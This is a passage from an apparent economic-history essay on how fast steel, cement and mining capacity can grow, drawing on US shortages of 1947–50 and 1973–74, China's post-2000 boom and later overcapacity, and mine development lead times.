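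### How far one sector can outgrow its economy

A sector that grows faster than the economy around it takes a rising share of the total. Take a sector that starts at 2% of GDP and grows 20% a year while GDP grows 5%. After *n* years its share is

2% × (1.20 ÷ 1.05)^*n*

which is 7.6% after ten years, 29% after twenty and 56% after twenty-five. Before year thirty the sector would be larger than the economy that contains it. The trouble starts much earlier than that. In the twentieth year the sector's own expansion is slightly larger than the growth of GDP, so everything else has begun to shrink. People would have to accept less food, housing and health care so that the sector could keep growing, and they would have to go on buying its product.

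These shares are measured in money, so a falling price delays the problem but doesn't remove it. If the sector's product became 5% cheaper each year relative to other goods, tonnage could grow by 20% a year and the sector's share of GDP would still reach only about 10% after twenty years.

National steel booms have stayed well within these bounds. In the 1960s, Japanese steel output grew by about 15.5% a year while GDP grew by about 10%. If steel prices had kept pace with other prices, the industry's share of GDP would have risen by a factor of about 1.6 over the decade.

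The arithmetic rules out a long boom in steel alone, but not 20% annual growth in steel if the whole economy grows at that rate. The growth of materials therefore depended on what kept whole economies from growing faster.

### Factories need people to run them

In a country that already has plenty of equipment, the number of workers limits how much more is worth building. A second lathe adds little to the output of a machinist who is busy with the first. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), an essay on artificial general intelligence, Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, argues that more factories would be of little use today because nobody would be free to staff them or to use the machines they made. He adds that people consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and that most of the rest replaces worn-out capital.

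A version of the stock formula leads to the same conclusion for investment. The share of output that an economy must invest is the sum of its growth rate and the rate at which capital wears out, multiplied by the ratio of capital to yearly output. If capital is worth three years' output, 5% of it wears out each year and the economy grows by 2%, investment takes 21% of output, and 15 of those 21 points replace worn-out capital. An economy that invested 45% could add capital at 10% a year, but its workforce would not grow that fast. As equipment per worker rose, each addition would raise output by less, and growth would slow again.

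Better-equipped workers produce more, and firms have added machines per worker for two centuries, so Binder's "not useful" is too strong if taken literally. Countries that could move people from farms into factories also kept heavy investment worthwhile for longer, which is probably one reason Japan could grow so fast.

Labour shortages have not usually limited mills' output in booms, either. The economist Joel Popkin wrote in 1977 that recent bottlenecks had come from too little plant and equipment in the basic materials industries, rather than too little labour. The workforce affects steel mainly through demand, because it limits how many factories, offices and lorries are worth owning. Binder expects machines to remove this limit by replacing workers.

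### Why a firm waits while prices are high

A steelmaker deciding whether to build has to guess at all of this for decades ahead, and steel plants are expensive. *Materials Shortages And Industrial Bottlenecks* (1981), a staff study by the US General Accounting Office, lists costs of $1.5 billion to $4 billion for an integrated steel mill, which makes steel from ore, and $300 million to $1 billion for an aluminium smelter. A study for the state of North Dakota found that the smallest efficient cement plant would cost at least $50 million, more than the $35 million that the industry's most profitable company had earned the year before.

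A firm cannot get its money back out of a finished plant, so it can gain by waiting for more information before building. Suppose a mill costs $1 billion and its owners want a return of 10% a year.

- If the boom lasts, the mill earns $150 million a year indefinitely, which is worth $1.5 billion at that rate of return.
- If the boom fades, the mill earns $60 million a year, worth $600 million.

With even odds, the mill is worth $1.05 billion on average, or $50 million more than it costs. But if the firm will know within a year whether the boom is lasting, it can wait and build only in the good case, where it gains $500 million. Half of that, discounted by a year, is about $227 million, more than four times the gain from building at once. Building at once would be better only if the mill earned more than $540 million a year in the good case, over three times as much as in the example.

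Real uncertainty seldom clears up in a year, so these numbers exaggerate the effect. They still show how a price can stay well above the full cost of a new plant while firms sensibly decline to build one.

Competition makes the decision to build harder. GAO explains that one producer's ammonia or cement is much like another's, so customers go to the cheapest seller and a single large firm can pull down the price for everyone. If ten steelmakers each see room for one more mill and all of them build, the price falls so far that none earns the return it expected. Competition can also push firms to build early, because a firm that waits may lose its customers to one that has already built.

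### The American steel dispute of 1947–50

After the Second World War, American steelmakers and the government argued publicly over whether to add steel capacity. Many people expected the economy to slump once orders for tanks and battleships ended, leaving steel mills idle. According to *The Leontief-BLS partnership* (Kohli 2001), the Bureau of Labor Statistics told officials in a confidential 1945 study that the capacity added during the war might prove too small, because so many people had put off building. The Bureau used an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from every other industry per unit of its own output. In 1947 three of its economists published estimates for 1950 and found that full employment would require more steel than any past peak.

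The estimates have since gained a reputation for precision. Binder writes that the economist Wassily Leontief, who devised the tables, projected the steel requirements of 1950 to within a couple of percentage points. Kohli, more cautiously, describes the Bureau's forecasts of postwar employment as roughly accurate and notes that their accuracy depended on assumptions about final demand and labour productivity as well as on the table.

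By the summer of 1947, a Senate subcommittee under Edward Martin of Pennsylvania had spent four months hearing from small businesses that could not get steel. Time reported that the subcommittee then summoned the heads of the biggest steel companies. Around the start of 1948, mills were running at 97.7% of capacity and producing a record peacetime tonnage. Yet Inland Steel's president, Wilfred Sykes, predicted that the industry could balance supply and demand during 1948 without any new capacity, according to Time. The Department of Commerce was less confident and extended export controls to about 95% of US iron and steel exports, excluding shipments to Canada.

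The companies were building, though more slowly than their critics wanted. U.S. Steel spent $198 million on property in the first nine months of 1948. Its president, Benjamin Fairless, told Congress that the industry hoped to make about 62 Mt of finished steel in 1949, nearly 3 Mt above the latest peacetime record. According to Time's summary, he argued that steelmakers could never have built the plants for this expansion without high earnings.

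In his January 1949 *State of the Union Address* (Teaching American History), President Truman asked Congress to authorise an immediate study of whether the country had enough capacity for steel and other scarce materials. He also requested government loans for new plants and, if private industry failed to act, plants built by the government itself. Time reported that critics, including Senator Homer Ferguson, called this a step toward socialism. Steelmakers dismissed the proposal as nonsense and said that demand would soon fall back. They seemed to be right about demand five months later, when, according to Time, U.S. Steel's largest subsidiary shut five furnaces in Pittsburgh for lack of orders and Republic Steel closed a blast furnace in Cleveland.

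American steel output fell from 80 Mt in 1948 to 71 Mt in 1949, then rose to 88 Mt in 1950 and 95 Mt in 1951, according to Boschan's figures. A strike also reduced output in 1949, so weak demand explains only part of the dip. The Korean War, which began in June 1950, then brought a rush of orders. When weekly output first passed 1.8 Mt, companies were announcing so many projects that the industry raised its forecast of its 1952 capacity from 104 Mt to 107 Mt within three weeks, Time reported. Bethlehem Steel alone planned to add 2.4 Mt of capacity, an increase of 16%, for $300 million.

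The size of the steel shortage in 1946–48 is hard to establish. Boschan estimated demand from the prewar relationship between steel and industrial production, and one version of his equation put demand 37 Mt above output over the three years. He suggested, purely as an illustration, that about 23 Mt of this might have been a true shortage and the rest an error in the equation. That would mean unmet demand of nearly 8 Mt a year, or about a tenth of 1948 output. He also found that industrial capacity as a whole grew much faster than steel capacity after the war. By 1950, steel capacity was less than 2 Mt above what industry needed at a normal rate of activity, which left little room for a boom.

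The later expansion suggests that steelmakers could have built sooner. Capacity rose 22%, from about 83 Mt at the start of 1948, as implied by the 97.7% figure, to the roughly 101 Mt that Boschan uses for 1952. GAO, drawing on an article by the economist Barry Bosworth, reports that the industry added about 45 Mt during the 1950s. In the 1960s it spent almost as much money but added only a tenth as much capacity, although steelmaking technology had not become worse at expansion.

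In 1950 the government reduced the risk of building through the Defense Production Act and faster tax write-offs. GAO notes that the materials industries received up to 80% of the funds. With these incentives and wartime demand, companies that had resisted expansion in 1949 went ahead with it. The shortage of 1947–48 therefore looks largely due to a lack of investment. The best check would be the 1947 order books of the firms that built furnaces.

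### The shortages of 1973–74

There is more evidence on why firms had not built more capacity before the next severe shortage, in the early 1970s. From the second quarter of 1972 to the second quarter of 1974, the US government's index of industrial materials prices rose from 120 to 231. Aluminium rose from about 21.5 cents a pound in early 1972 to around 50 cents in 1974, and traders sometimes could not find any. Steel mills relaxed the tolerances on many shipments, and paper mills offered fewer grades so that their machines would stop less often.

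In 1976 a national commission blamed the episode on a worldwide surge in demand, panic buying and too little capacity. It attributed the lack of capacity largely to the government, citing an overvalued dollar, uncertainty over environmental rules, and price controls. GAO agreed that capacity was short but thought the companies' behaviour had mattered at least as much.

GAO argues that until the early 1960s, materials producers had a tacit understanding about margins and accepted lower sales in recessions rather than start a price war. Then many managers began to pursue growth. A maker of office machines could grow by launching new products, but a steelmaker could win sales only by undercutting other steelmakers. Companies borrowed heavily to grow. From 1964 to 1970, manufacturers' debt grew relative to sales five times as fast as it had between 1947 and 1964.

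Price-cutting did little damage while plants were full. When the recession of 1970 left capacity idle, no firm could tell how far its competitors would cut prices, and prices fell. Aluminium with a list price of 29 cents a pound sold for less than 22 cents through most of the recession. The table compares 1971 with 1961, the previous comparable recession year.

| Industry | Profit on sales, 1961 | Profit on sales, 1971 | Capacity utilisation, 1961 | Capacity utilisation, 1971 |
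|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steel | 4.6% | 2.6% | 69% | 78% |
| Paper | 4.7% | 2.3% | 85% | 92% |
| Cement | 5.8% | 4.5% | 73% | 88% |
| Petroleum refining | 10.3% | 8.3% | 89% | 94% |

The cement profits are for all producers of stone, clay and glass products. In every row, plants ran closer to capacity in 1971 than in 1961 but earned less. Many firms took the low profits as a sign that their industry had too much capacity, and closed plants or put off new ones, although several industries were close to running out of capacity.

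The timing is consistent with the view that low profits held back investment. GAO puts the minimum time to install new capacity at 21 months, so a plant ready in early 1973 would have needed a decision by mid-1971, when profits were near their lowest. The same lead time weakens the argument that price controls, which began in August 1971, caused the shortages. The controls could hardly have delayed many plants due before mid-1974, when the shortages were already easing. For much of 1972 the controls did not hold prices down, because steel and chemical firms could not get the increases that the rules allowed.

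GAO estimates that environmental rules added about 10% to the cost of new capacity and discouraged investment about half as much as poor profits did. Lack of money does not seem to have been the main obstacle either. Manufacturers' debt fell relative to sales between the end of 1969 and the end of 1973, which suggests they could have financed more plants than they chose to build.

The 1973 peak in demand was ordinary, but there was unusually little capacity to meet it. American industrial production grew by 4.1% a year from 1968 to 1973, compared with 4.5% from 1953 to 1968. Firms added inventories worth 1.2% of GDP in 1973, less than in several earlier boom years.

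GAO's evidence that managers' attitudes changed is thin, consisting mostly of remarks in the trade press. GAO also warns that measures of utilisation are imprecise over time. The profit figures are firmer, and they support the view that low investment caused the shortage, whether or not growth fever caused the low profits. The world boom also mattered because it kept Americans from filling the gap with imports, as they might have if foreign mills had been idle.

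The recession of 1975 largely ended the shortages. Firms that had hoarded materials stopped ordering and used their stocks instead, which made the slump worse. A producer who ordered a plant in response to the high prices of mid-1973 could not have opened it before the spring of 1975.

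## Was China's steel and cement boom limited by demand or by capacity?

American steelmakers put off building in the late 1940s because they expected demand to fall, whereas Chinese steelmakers and cement makers after 2000 kept adding plants even when demand no longer required them. Crude steel output rose from 129 Mt in 2000 (SteelOrbis 2014) to 823 Mt in 2014, and cement output rose from about 600 Mt to 2,480 Mt. Steel was probably scarce early in the boom, around 2003–05, but by 2012 both industries could make far more than they could sell at a price that covered costs.

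### Steel was short at first

Hardly anyone had planned for the boom. A paper from about 2001, now on the website of the global union federation IndustriALL, cites data from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) implying that closures would cut world steelmaking capacity by 24 Mt, to 1,038 Mt by 2005, and still leave a surplus of nearly 20%. China was to close 6 Mt. *Capacity Developments in the World Steel Industry* (Sekiguchi, Otsuka and colleagues, 2016) puts actual world capacity in 2005 at 1,350 Mt. A steelmaker who believed the forecast had no reason to order a furnace in 2001, so the shortage that followed was at least partly due to a lack of investment.

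China covered the gap between steel demand and domestic output with imports. In 2003 it imported about 37 Mt of steel products and exported about 7 Mt. Trade was close to balance in 2005, and in 2006 China became a clear net exporter, with exports of about 43 Mt and imports of less than 20 Mt. Its own steel use grew by more than 10% a year over that period, so the mills caught up while demand was still growing fast.

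Chinese builders who couldn't get domestic steel could import it from Japan or Korea at the world price, so they would have gone without only if mills were short of capacity worldwide. Whether mills were short depends on which figures one uses, because the Economic Policy Institute, an American think tank, has published two series that disagree. *Global crude steel production, capacity, and capacity utilization, 2000–2013* puts world mills at 83–86% of capacity from 2004 to 2007, while the later *Soaring steel capacity glut fuels steel market instability* puts them at 71–74%. Output is the same in both, but the later series includes about 230 Mt more capacity in 2005.

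The table shows both alongside the Chinese figures. Chinese capacity for 2005, 2007, 2009, 2012 and 2014 comes from Sekiguchi and colleagues. The 2009 output comes from the Congressional Research Service's *China's Steel Industry and Its Impact on the United States*, and both 2011 figures come from the Reserve Bank of Australia's (RBA) *Statement on Monetary Policy* (2012). The 2013 row sums the totals for large and small mills that the trading platform metaljunction (2014) reported from the China Iron and Steel Association.

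| Year | China: capacity (Mt) | China: output (Mt) | China: utilisation | World utilisation, earlier EPI series | World utilisation, later EPI series |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | 424 | about 355 | 84% | 83% | 71% |
| 2007 | 589 | about 490 | 83% | 85% | 74% |
| 2009 | 718 | 567 | 79% | 68% | 61% |
| 2011 | 850 | 680 | 80% | 78% | 69% |
| 2012 | 960 | about 731 | 76% | 76% | 68% |
| 2013 | 1,106 | 822 | 74% | 75% | 70% |
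| 2014 | 1,140 | 823 | 72% | | 70% |

The Chinese percentages for the early years are too low. Capacity figures of this kind usually describe the end of the year, and in a fast-growing industry they include many plants that were still under construction in January. Chinese capacity grew by almost 18% a year from 2005 to 2007. If it grew at about that rate during 2005, average capacity that year was about 390 Mt, and the mills ran at 91% of capacity. The same correction raises the 2014 figure only from 72% to about 75%. Chinese mills were therefore close to full capacity in 2005 but clearly below it in 2014.

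Even the later figures are uncertain. SteelOrbis put "effective (real)" Chinese capacity in 2014 at about 964 Mt, well below the nominal 1,140 Mt, which would mean utilisation of about 85%. Output is uncertain too. The steel news service Kallanish noted in *Chinas crude steel output rises 0.9% to 822m t in 2014* (2015) that the statistics bureau had just added more than 31 Mt to its total for 2013. Spare capacity also varied by type of firm. In 2013 the steel association's 88 members ran at 79% of capacity and smaller firms at 60%.

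Prices and profits are better evidence of a glut than utilisation is. Asian Metal's *China's steel industry profit margin only 3.5% this year* (2010) quotes an industry ministry source who put steel's profit margin in 2010 at 3.5%, the lowest of any industry, against an average of 6%. Mills were then paying several times as much for ore as in the early 2000s, so much of what steel buyers paid went to mining companies. Chinese steel prices fell from September 2011. The RBA reported that a year later many mills had very thin margins and banks had begun to restrict their credit.

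Steel prices fell throughout 2015, utilisation dropped below 67% and the industry as a whole lost money, according to press reports translated in *China steel capacity utilization soars* (2016), on the blog Investing in Chinese Stocks. By the third week of May 2016, blast furnaces at a sample of mills were running at 89%. The two percentages aren't comparable, because the first covers steelmaking capacity across the industry and the second covers furnace volume at the sampled mills. Still, owners relit many furnaces within months of a price recovery, so they evidently had ore, coal and power and had lacked only profitable orders.

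### How long a mill took to build, and what it cost

China built individual steelworks quickly, but not extraordinarily fast. Shougang, a state-owned steelmaker, started building a coastal plant at Caofeidian, east of Beijing, in March 2007 and lit the first blast furnace about 26 months later, in May 2009. GAO gave 21 months as the minimum for new American capacity in the 1970s. The German company ThyssenKrupp took much longer, nearly four years from 2006, to build a plant about half the size near Rio de Janeiro.

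China stood out more for the number of projects it could run at once. The Caofeidian plant can make nearly 10 Mt a year. Between 2005 and 2014 China added an average of 80 Mt of capacity a year, equivalent to eight Caofeidians, although most of the actual plants were smaller. The additions were fairly steady, at about 82 Mt a year in 2005–07, 65 Mt in 2007–09, 81 Mt in 2009–12 and 90 Mt in 2012–14, when mills were using the smallest share of their capacity.

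That steadiness could mean that China's engineers and equipment makers could never add more than 80–90 Mt of capacity a year. If so, builders limited the growth of capacity, and the limit fell from almost 18% a year in 2005–07 to 9% in 2012–14 as the industry grew. Weakening profits would also explain why additions did not accelerate, and they fit the evidence better, since mill owners in 2013 had little reason to want more capacity. The order books of Chinese furnace makers would help to show which explanation is right.

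Outside China, projects often stalled before construction began. Sekiguchi and colleagues report that Indian steelmakers had trouble acquiring land and getting environmental and forest permits, and that most of India's new capacity therefore came from expanding existing plants. In Africa and the Middle East, several projects waited for power connections. Chinese developers usually had local government support. *China overcapacity problems worsen over 2008-2015*, a news report on a study by the European Union Chamber of Commerce in China, describes regional governments that pursued growth, blocked mergers for fear of losing tax revenue and had little incentive to close failing firms.

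Chinese steel capacity was also cheap to build. Sekiguchi and colleagues list a Brazilian plant that cost $4.29 billion for 3 Mt of yearly capacity, or $1,430 per tonne, and a Venezuelan one that cost $3.8 billion for 1.55 Mt, or about $2,450 per tonne. SteelOrbis put the Chinese steel industry's total capital spending at $82 billion in 2013 and about $70 billion in 2014. Capacity rose by 180 Mt between 2012 and 2014, so the industry spent about $840 per tonne added. The new capacity itself probably cost less, because the spending also paid for modernising old plants and replacing closed ones.

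Costs varied widely around the average. Caofeidian cost about $1,000 per tonne of capacity. In 2003 Tieben, a private company in Jiangsu province, planned to build 8.4 Mt of capacity for about $1.3 billion, or roughly $150 a tonne. Tieben never finished its mill, so that figure is only the promoter's budget. But even at several times that cost, a basic Chinese mill could pay for itself at margins that would have bankrupted a Brazilian one.

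### Power, coal and ore

The best case for a supply limit comes from 2003 and 2004, when electricity and coal were short across much of China. About two dozen provinces rationed power in 2004. Steel output still rose from about 222 Mt in 2003 to about 355 Mt in 2005, or 26% a year, much faster than its average for the decade and faster than at any later time. The power shortage may have kept it from growing even faster.

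Steelmakers could get around the electricity shortage partly because they relied mainly on blast furnaces, which run mostly on coke and give off waste gases that can generate part of a plant's electricity. Electric arc furnaces, which melt scrap, need far more power from the grid. *The Relationship between Bulk Commodity and Chinese Steel Prices* (2013) attributes the small share of scrap-based steelmaking in China to a lack of scrap and to difficulties with electricity supply in some regions. The shortage therefore pushed China towards steel made from ore and had less effect on total output. It also did not last, as power companies added about 100 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2006 alone, roughly a quarter of the country's total at the end of 2003.

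Iron ore was a longer-lasting problem. China's share of world iron ore demand rose from 20% in 1991 to 73% in 2013, according to the World Bank's *Commodity demand during major industrialization periods*. Chinese mills got the ore they wanted, but at prices far above what it cost to mine. Expensive ore raises the price of steel, so some buyers who would have paid the old price go without.

The elasticity formula gives a rough estimate of how much scarce ore reduced steel output. A blast furnace needs about 1.6 tonnes of ore for each tonne of steel, so if scarcity raised the price of ore by $100 a tonne, steel that would have sold for $500 would cost $660. If steel has the same elasticity as copper, 0.4, buyers would have bought 1.32^0.4, or about 1.12, times as much steel at $500 as at $660. Spread over ten years, that adds a little more than one percentage point to annual growth, in a decade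 when Chinese steel output grew by about 17% a year. Even if the true effect were twice as large, scarce ore would have slowed the boom but would not have been its main limit.

### Officials tried to stop the building

Beijing began to worry about too many mills while China was still a net importer of steel. In late 2003 it told provinces to curb what it called blind investment in steel, aluminium and cement. The next spring it raised from 25% to 40% the share of a steel project's cost that owners had to fund themselves, and it stopped work on the Tieben mill, which had been under construction for less than a year.

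Such a campaign is hard to classify. Customers wanted the steel and builders were ready to supply the plant, but the government thought the demand would not last and stopped some firms from investing. The effect is the same as when private investors hold back because they doubt future demand, so it belongs with investment limits.

It does not seem to have prevented much, as capacity grew by 39% in the two years after 2005. The European Chamber (2016) called the central government's later efforts to deal with excess capacity ineffectual as well. Its president, Joerg Wuttke, said that China had approved huge new projects after 2008 and let utilisation in steel, aluminium and chemicals fall sharply. Local governments usually put growth ahead of orders from Beijing.

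### Cement

Cement is a better test than steel of what domestic industry could do, because China could not import enough to cover a shortage. Cement is rarely shipped far, and no country had hundreds of millions of tonnes to spare, so Chinese kilns had to supply nearly all the cement that Chinese builders used.

China's cement producers expanded partly with old technology. Price, Hasanbeigi and colleagues found that nearly 40% of the 1,388 Mt of cement China produced in 2008 still came from vertical shaft kilns, which are small, relatively obsolete and cheap. Most of the rest came from modern rotary kilns. In Shandong, the largest cement-producing province, output grew by 10% a year from 2000 to 2008, mainly from rotary kilns. Builders were therefore putting up new kilns to meet growing demand while preparing to replace more than 500 Mt of old capacity, so they must have been able to add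 kilns faster than total output grew.

A standard Chinese rotary kiln took about a year to build, compared with two to three years in Europe or North America. It cost roughly $50 per tonne of yearly capacity, perhaps a third of the usual cost elsewhere. Limestone is common, so cement firms, unlike steelmakers, didn't depend on foreign mines. Coal and electricity were the inputs most likely to limit their output.

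Global Cement's *China cleared for landing* (2012) reports that Liu Ming, an official of China's planning agency, announced at the end of March 2012 that the country faced five years of excess cement capacity. Liu repeated the warning in November, when officials recommended stricter controls on new plants. The agency put utilisation that year at 69%, though Global Cement noted that Western commentators thought it was nearer 50%. At either rate, kilns could have produced much more in 2012, two years before output peaked. World Cement's *China* (2015) puts 2014 output at 2,480 Mt.

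By late 2015 China's cement industry was using 65% of its capacity, and 1,339 companies, or 40% of the total, were losing money, according to Global Cement's *Capacity utilisation of China's cement industry falls to 65%*. The industry lost $2.63 billion in the first three quarters of the year, and insiders expected at least 500 Mt of low-grade capacity to close. Output of about 2,350 Mt at 65% utilisation implies capacity of about 3,600 Mt. Bose gives a similar figure of 3,500 Mt in *India faces headwinds from China's cement success*, so few of the closures had happened by the time of that article.

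Coordinated winter shutdowns may also have lowered utilisation in cement. Building slows in the north in winter, and the industry and officials agreed to stop many kilns there at the same time each year. This resembles a cartel, but if it had worked as one, 40% of Chinese cement firms would not have been losing money.

The evidence on cement is thinner before 2012. Production grew by 14.5% a year from 2002 to 2006, faster than over the boom as a whole, and some provinces may have run short at times. But firms could add kilns within about a year, so a local shortage would have been brief unless the power supply also failed.

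### Who was buying

If both industries had spare capacity for most of the boom, demand limited their growth. Chinese demand was unusual, however, because the state financed so much of it.

Much of China's demand would have existed in any industrialising country. The urban share of its population rose from 20% in 1980 to more than 60% in 2020. The United States took 80 years, from 1860 to 1940, to urbanise to a similar degree, according to the World Bank. New city residents needed homes, and housing, infrastructure and manufacturing were the main uses of steel. Holloway, Roberts and Rush (2010), economists at the Australian central bank, found that the rise in China's steel output per unit of GDP was broadly similar to earlier rises in other industrialising countries.

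The state's contribution is easiest to see in 2009. In November 2008, as exports collapsed in the world financial crisis, Beijing announced a 4 trillion yuan spending programme, and state banks lent heavily to local governments and developers. Chinese steel output rose 13%, from 500 Mt in 2008 to 567 Mt in 2009. By the EPI's earlier figures, output in the rest of the world fell 20%, from about 843 Mt to 670 Mt. Yu and Yang (2010), in *China's Steel Industry*, expected that high state investment in steel-intensive sectors would sustain the industry. Chinese mills met the extra orders from existing plants and ones already under construction, which is strong evidence that a lack of orders had held them back in 2008.

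The government could also reduce demand. The RBA reported that steel demand slowed from early 2011, partly because Beijing withdrew the stimulus. Officials also limited how many homes people could buy and how much developers could borrow. Some households that wanted flats and could afford them were not allowed to buy, so policy reduced private demand in those years as well as adding public demand.

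It is hard to separate private from public demand for steel and cement. For example, a family buys a flat with its savings and a mortgage from a state bank. The developer built the block with borrowed money, on land the city sold, beside a metro line the city financed with loans. The family wanted a home, but the steel in it might have been ordered ten years later, or never, if each lender had charged a rate that reflected the risk.

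Cheap credit raises demand for steel even if the price of steel stays the same. Suppose a metro line costs $1 billion and will last indefinitely. A city that can borrow at 3% pays $30 million a year in interest, and one that borrows at 8% pays $80 million. If the line is worth $50 million a year to the city, it orders the steel only if it can borrow at 3%. A local government that expects Beijing to rescue it if it can't repay will order even more.

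China's boom was demand-limited in the sense that buyers would not have taken more steel on the credit terms the state offered. People may still have wanted more buildings, and the state could have offered more credit. The boom is stronger evidence against a physical ceiling because officials pushed orders well above what private buyers would have financed on their own, and after the first few years industry still supplied everything ordered, with capacity left over.

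Subsidies to producers kept output higher than demand at full cost would have justified. In the worst years, many mills and kilns sold below cost and stayed open because banks and local governments supported them. Buyers took 804 Mt of Chinese steel in 2015 only because prices did not cover production costs. The European Chamber's report, quoted by the German broadcaster DW, described steel production as "completely untethered from real market demand". The research institute MERICS, in *Beyond overcapacity*, likewise attributes the overinvestment of the mid-2010s in steel, aluminium, cement and glass to state support.

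### Closures, caps and the surplus in 2026

In 2016 Beijing set out to close 100–150 Mt of steel capacity within five years, and it declared the upper target met in 2018. In 2017 it also shut about 140 Mt of small induction furnaces, which melted scrap into poor-quality steel that mostly escaped official statistics. World capacity utilisation rose from 69% in 2016 to 79% in 2019 in the EPI's later series. Capacity barely changed, at about 2,370 Mt in 2016 and 2,360 Mt in 2019, so the rise came from higher output. Part of that increase probably came from legal mills taking over the induction furnaces' customers, which raised recorded output but not actual production. MERICS concludes that Beijing reduced the number of firms but wrote off little excess capacity.

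*China Steel Output Hit 7-Year Low on Property Market Slump* (2026) reports that the government has also held down steel output since 2021 to limit carbon emissions. Idle Chinese mills are therefore no longer a sign of weak demand alone. But demand is weak. The OECD estimates that Chinese steel use fell by 6.9% in 2025, to 831 Mt, according to SteelOrbis's *Global steel demand recovery to remain weak as excess capacity crisis deepens* (2026). In January 2026 Beijing dropped the "three red lines", which had limited property developers' borrowing, but the OECD does not expect a quick recovery. China's National Bureau of Statistics (2026) reported that property investment in the first ten months of 2026 was 21.6% lower than a year earlier and infrastructure investment was 5.1% lower.

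Chinese mills made 725 Mt of crude steel from January to September 2026, 2.9% less than a year earlier, according to steel association figures in *中国钢铁工业协会公布9月全国粗钢产量7359万吨，同比增长0.1%* (JRJ, 2026). In October they made 70.8 Mt, down 1.6% (Silva, 2026, *Global crude steel production falls by 1.1% in October*). Many mills have turned to foreign customers. Exports reached a record 131 Mt in 2025, more than the European Union produced, according to the OECD's *International efforts to address the steel crisis are intensifying*.

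The OECD estimates that world steel capacity exceeded demand by 640 Mt in 2025 and projects that the gap will reach 745 Mt by 2028. China accounted for 54% of the gap in the third quarter of 2025. EUROMETAL's *Global steel excess capacity set to reach 745 million mt by 2028* (2026) gives world capacity as 2,445 Mt, so about a quarter of it was surplus. That surplus is larger than China's entire steel industry was in 2007. Subsidies help sustain it. The OECD estimates that, relative to its assets, the typical Chinese steel firm received 15 times as much support in 2024 as a typical firm elsewhere.

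Cement output has fallen further. China produced 1,693 Mt in 2025, the least since 2010, according to SunSirs' *2025 Cement Output Drops to 1.693 Billion Tons* (2026). SunSirs' *The Cement Industry in 2026* (2026) reports that kilns making clinker, the material that plants grind into cement, ran at 48% of capacity. If that rate held for cement as a whole, China had about 1,800 Mt of idle capacity, more than it produced that year. Outside China, cement volumes grew by 3.3% in 2025, according to an analyst quoted by S&P Global (2026).

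In the first nine months of 2026, cement output fell by another 8.6%, to 1,131 Mt, the Chinese newspaper Economic Daily reported in *水泥价格有望持续修复 行业全年扭亏难度仍大* (2026). Prices fell below cost in most places over the summer, then began to recover in September. Exports of cement and clinker nearly tripled but were only 21 Mt, less than 2% of output, so foreign buyers cannot absorb the surplus as they have some of the surplus steel.

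About 60% of cement firms lost money in the first half of the year, and more than 20 had entered bankruptcy proceedings or something close to them by October, according to the Securities Times newspaper article *低端产能加速出清 水泥行业市场集中度进一步提升* (2026). An analyst cited in the article says that about 200 Mt of capacity has left the industry through a scheme that requires firms to retire old kilns to build new ones. Some other firms have in effect shut down and kept only their production permits and quarry rights, hoping that a larger company will buy them.

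## Why did mines respond more slowly than mills and smelters?

Chinese companies in the 2000s could build a steelworks in about two years and a cement kiln in about one. The mining companies that supplied them needed most of a decade to catch up, although geologists knew of plenty of ore. A steelworks can be built almost anywhere with a port or a railway, and its engineers can copy the last one they built, but a mine has to be where the ore is. Someone also has to find and measure the deposit, get permission to dig and raise the money before construction can start.

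### From deposit to metal

A copper mine starts with geologists drilling a promising site, usually in several rounds because the results of each round determine where they drill next. Engineers then study whether a mine would be profitable. The company applies for land, water and environmental permits and looks for lenders. Once it has the permits and loans, contractors strip away the rock above the ore or sink shafts. They also build a concentrator, which grinds the ore and separates the grains containing copper, and often a power line, a railway and a port. The smelter that turns the concentrate into metal can be on another continent, and companies can build one much as they would build a steelworks.

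S&P Global studied how long 268 mines in 23 countries took to go from discovery to production. International Copper Association Australia's *The Long Road To Copper* reports an average of 24.1 years, of which discovery, exploration and studies typically took almost 12. The table divides the rest by assuming that construction takes three years.

| Stage | Main source of delay | Typical time | Basis |
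|---|---|---|---|
| Finding, drilling and studying the deposit | Search | almost 12 years | S&P's 268 mines |
| Permits, land and finance, including years of waiting | Permission and money | about 9 years | What is left of the 24.1 |
| Mine, concentrator, railway and port | Physical work | about 3 years | Assumption; Fortescue took just over 2 |
| Smelter or steelworks | Physical work | about 2 years | 26 months at Caofeidian; GAO's American minimum of 21 months |

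Fortescue, an Australian company, started up in 2003 with no mine, railway or port. In early 2006 it began building all three in the iron-rich Pilbara region, including about 250 km of track, and it loaded its first ship in May 2008. The physical work can take much longer when the ore is deep. At Resolution, a copper project in Arizona, the ore is a kilometre underground.

S&P's average lead times for mines depend heavily on which mines are included. Manalo (2026), in *From Discovery to Delay*, found an average of 14 years for 203 operating mines but nearly 30 for 29 projects that had finished feasibility studies but not yet opened. S&P Global (2024) put the US average at almost 29 years by assuming that all idle US projects would start by 2030. S&P Global (2025) gave 19.1 years for the United States and 15.5 for the world. According to Mining Weekly's *US mine development timeline second-longest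 in world, S&P Global says*, the National Mining Association, a US trade group, paid for part of the 2024 study, though S&P said the group had no substantive input.

In the 2024 study, mines took an average of 34 years to open in Zambia, 27 in Canada and 20 in Australia, but roughly 10 to 15 in Ghana, Laos and the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Differences in rock and remoteness probably explain only part of the variation. Zambia nationalised its copper mines around 1970 and sold them about thirty years later, and few investors wanted to open new ones there in between.

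Mines have also been taking longer to open. Manalo (2024) found that the average time from discovery to opening rose from 12.7 years for mines that opened in 2005–09 to 17.9 years for those that opened in 2020–23. He attributes the rise to longer exploration, permitting and studies, and to a longer wait for finance and construction permits after the studies. His later comparison, in which unopened projects take five times as long as mines did in the 1990s, exaggerates the change because it includes only mines discovered since 1990. Any of those that opened in the 1990s must have taken less than ten years.

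Average lead times counted from discovery overstate how long a company needs to open a mine once prices rise. They include years when there was little demand for the metal, and a company can usually choose from deposits found decades ago. Russia's Bystrinskoye copper mine opened 32 years after discovery and the Celestial nickel mine in the Philippines after 29, and both had trouble raising money. The lead time from the decision to build is closer to the three years in the table.

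Getting permission can still delay a mine even when a company has the money and wants to build. Resolution's deposit lies under land that Native American tribes consider sacred. A court blocked the transfer of the land in 2025 and allowed it in March 2026. The company still needs state permits for water, air and waste, and Rio Tinto's copper chief has said production may not start until the mid-2030s, about forty years after the discovery.

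### The iron ore and coal boom of 2003–2012

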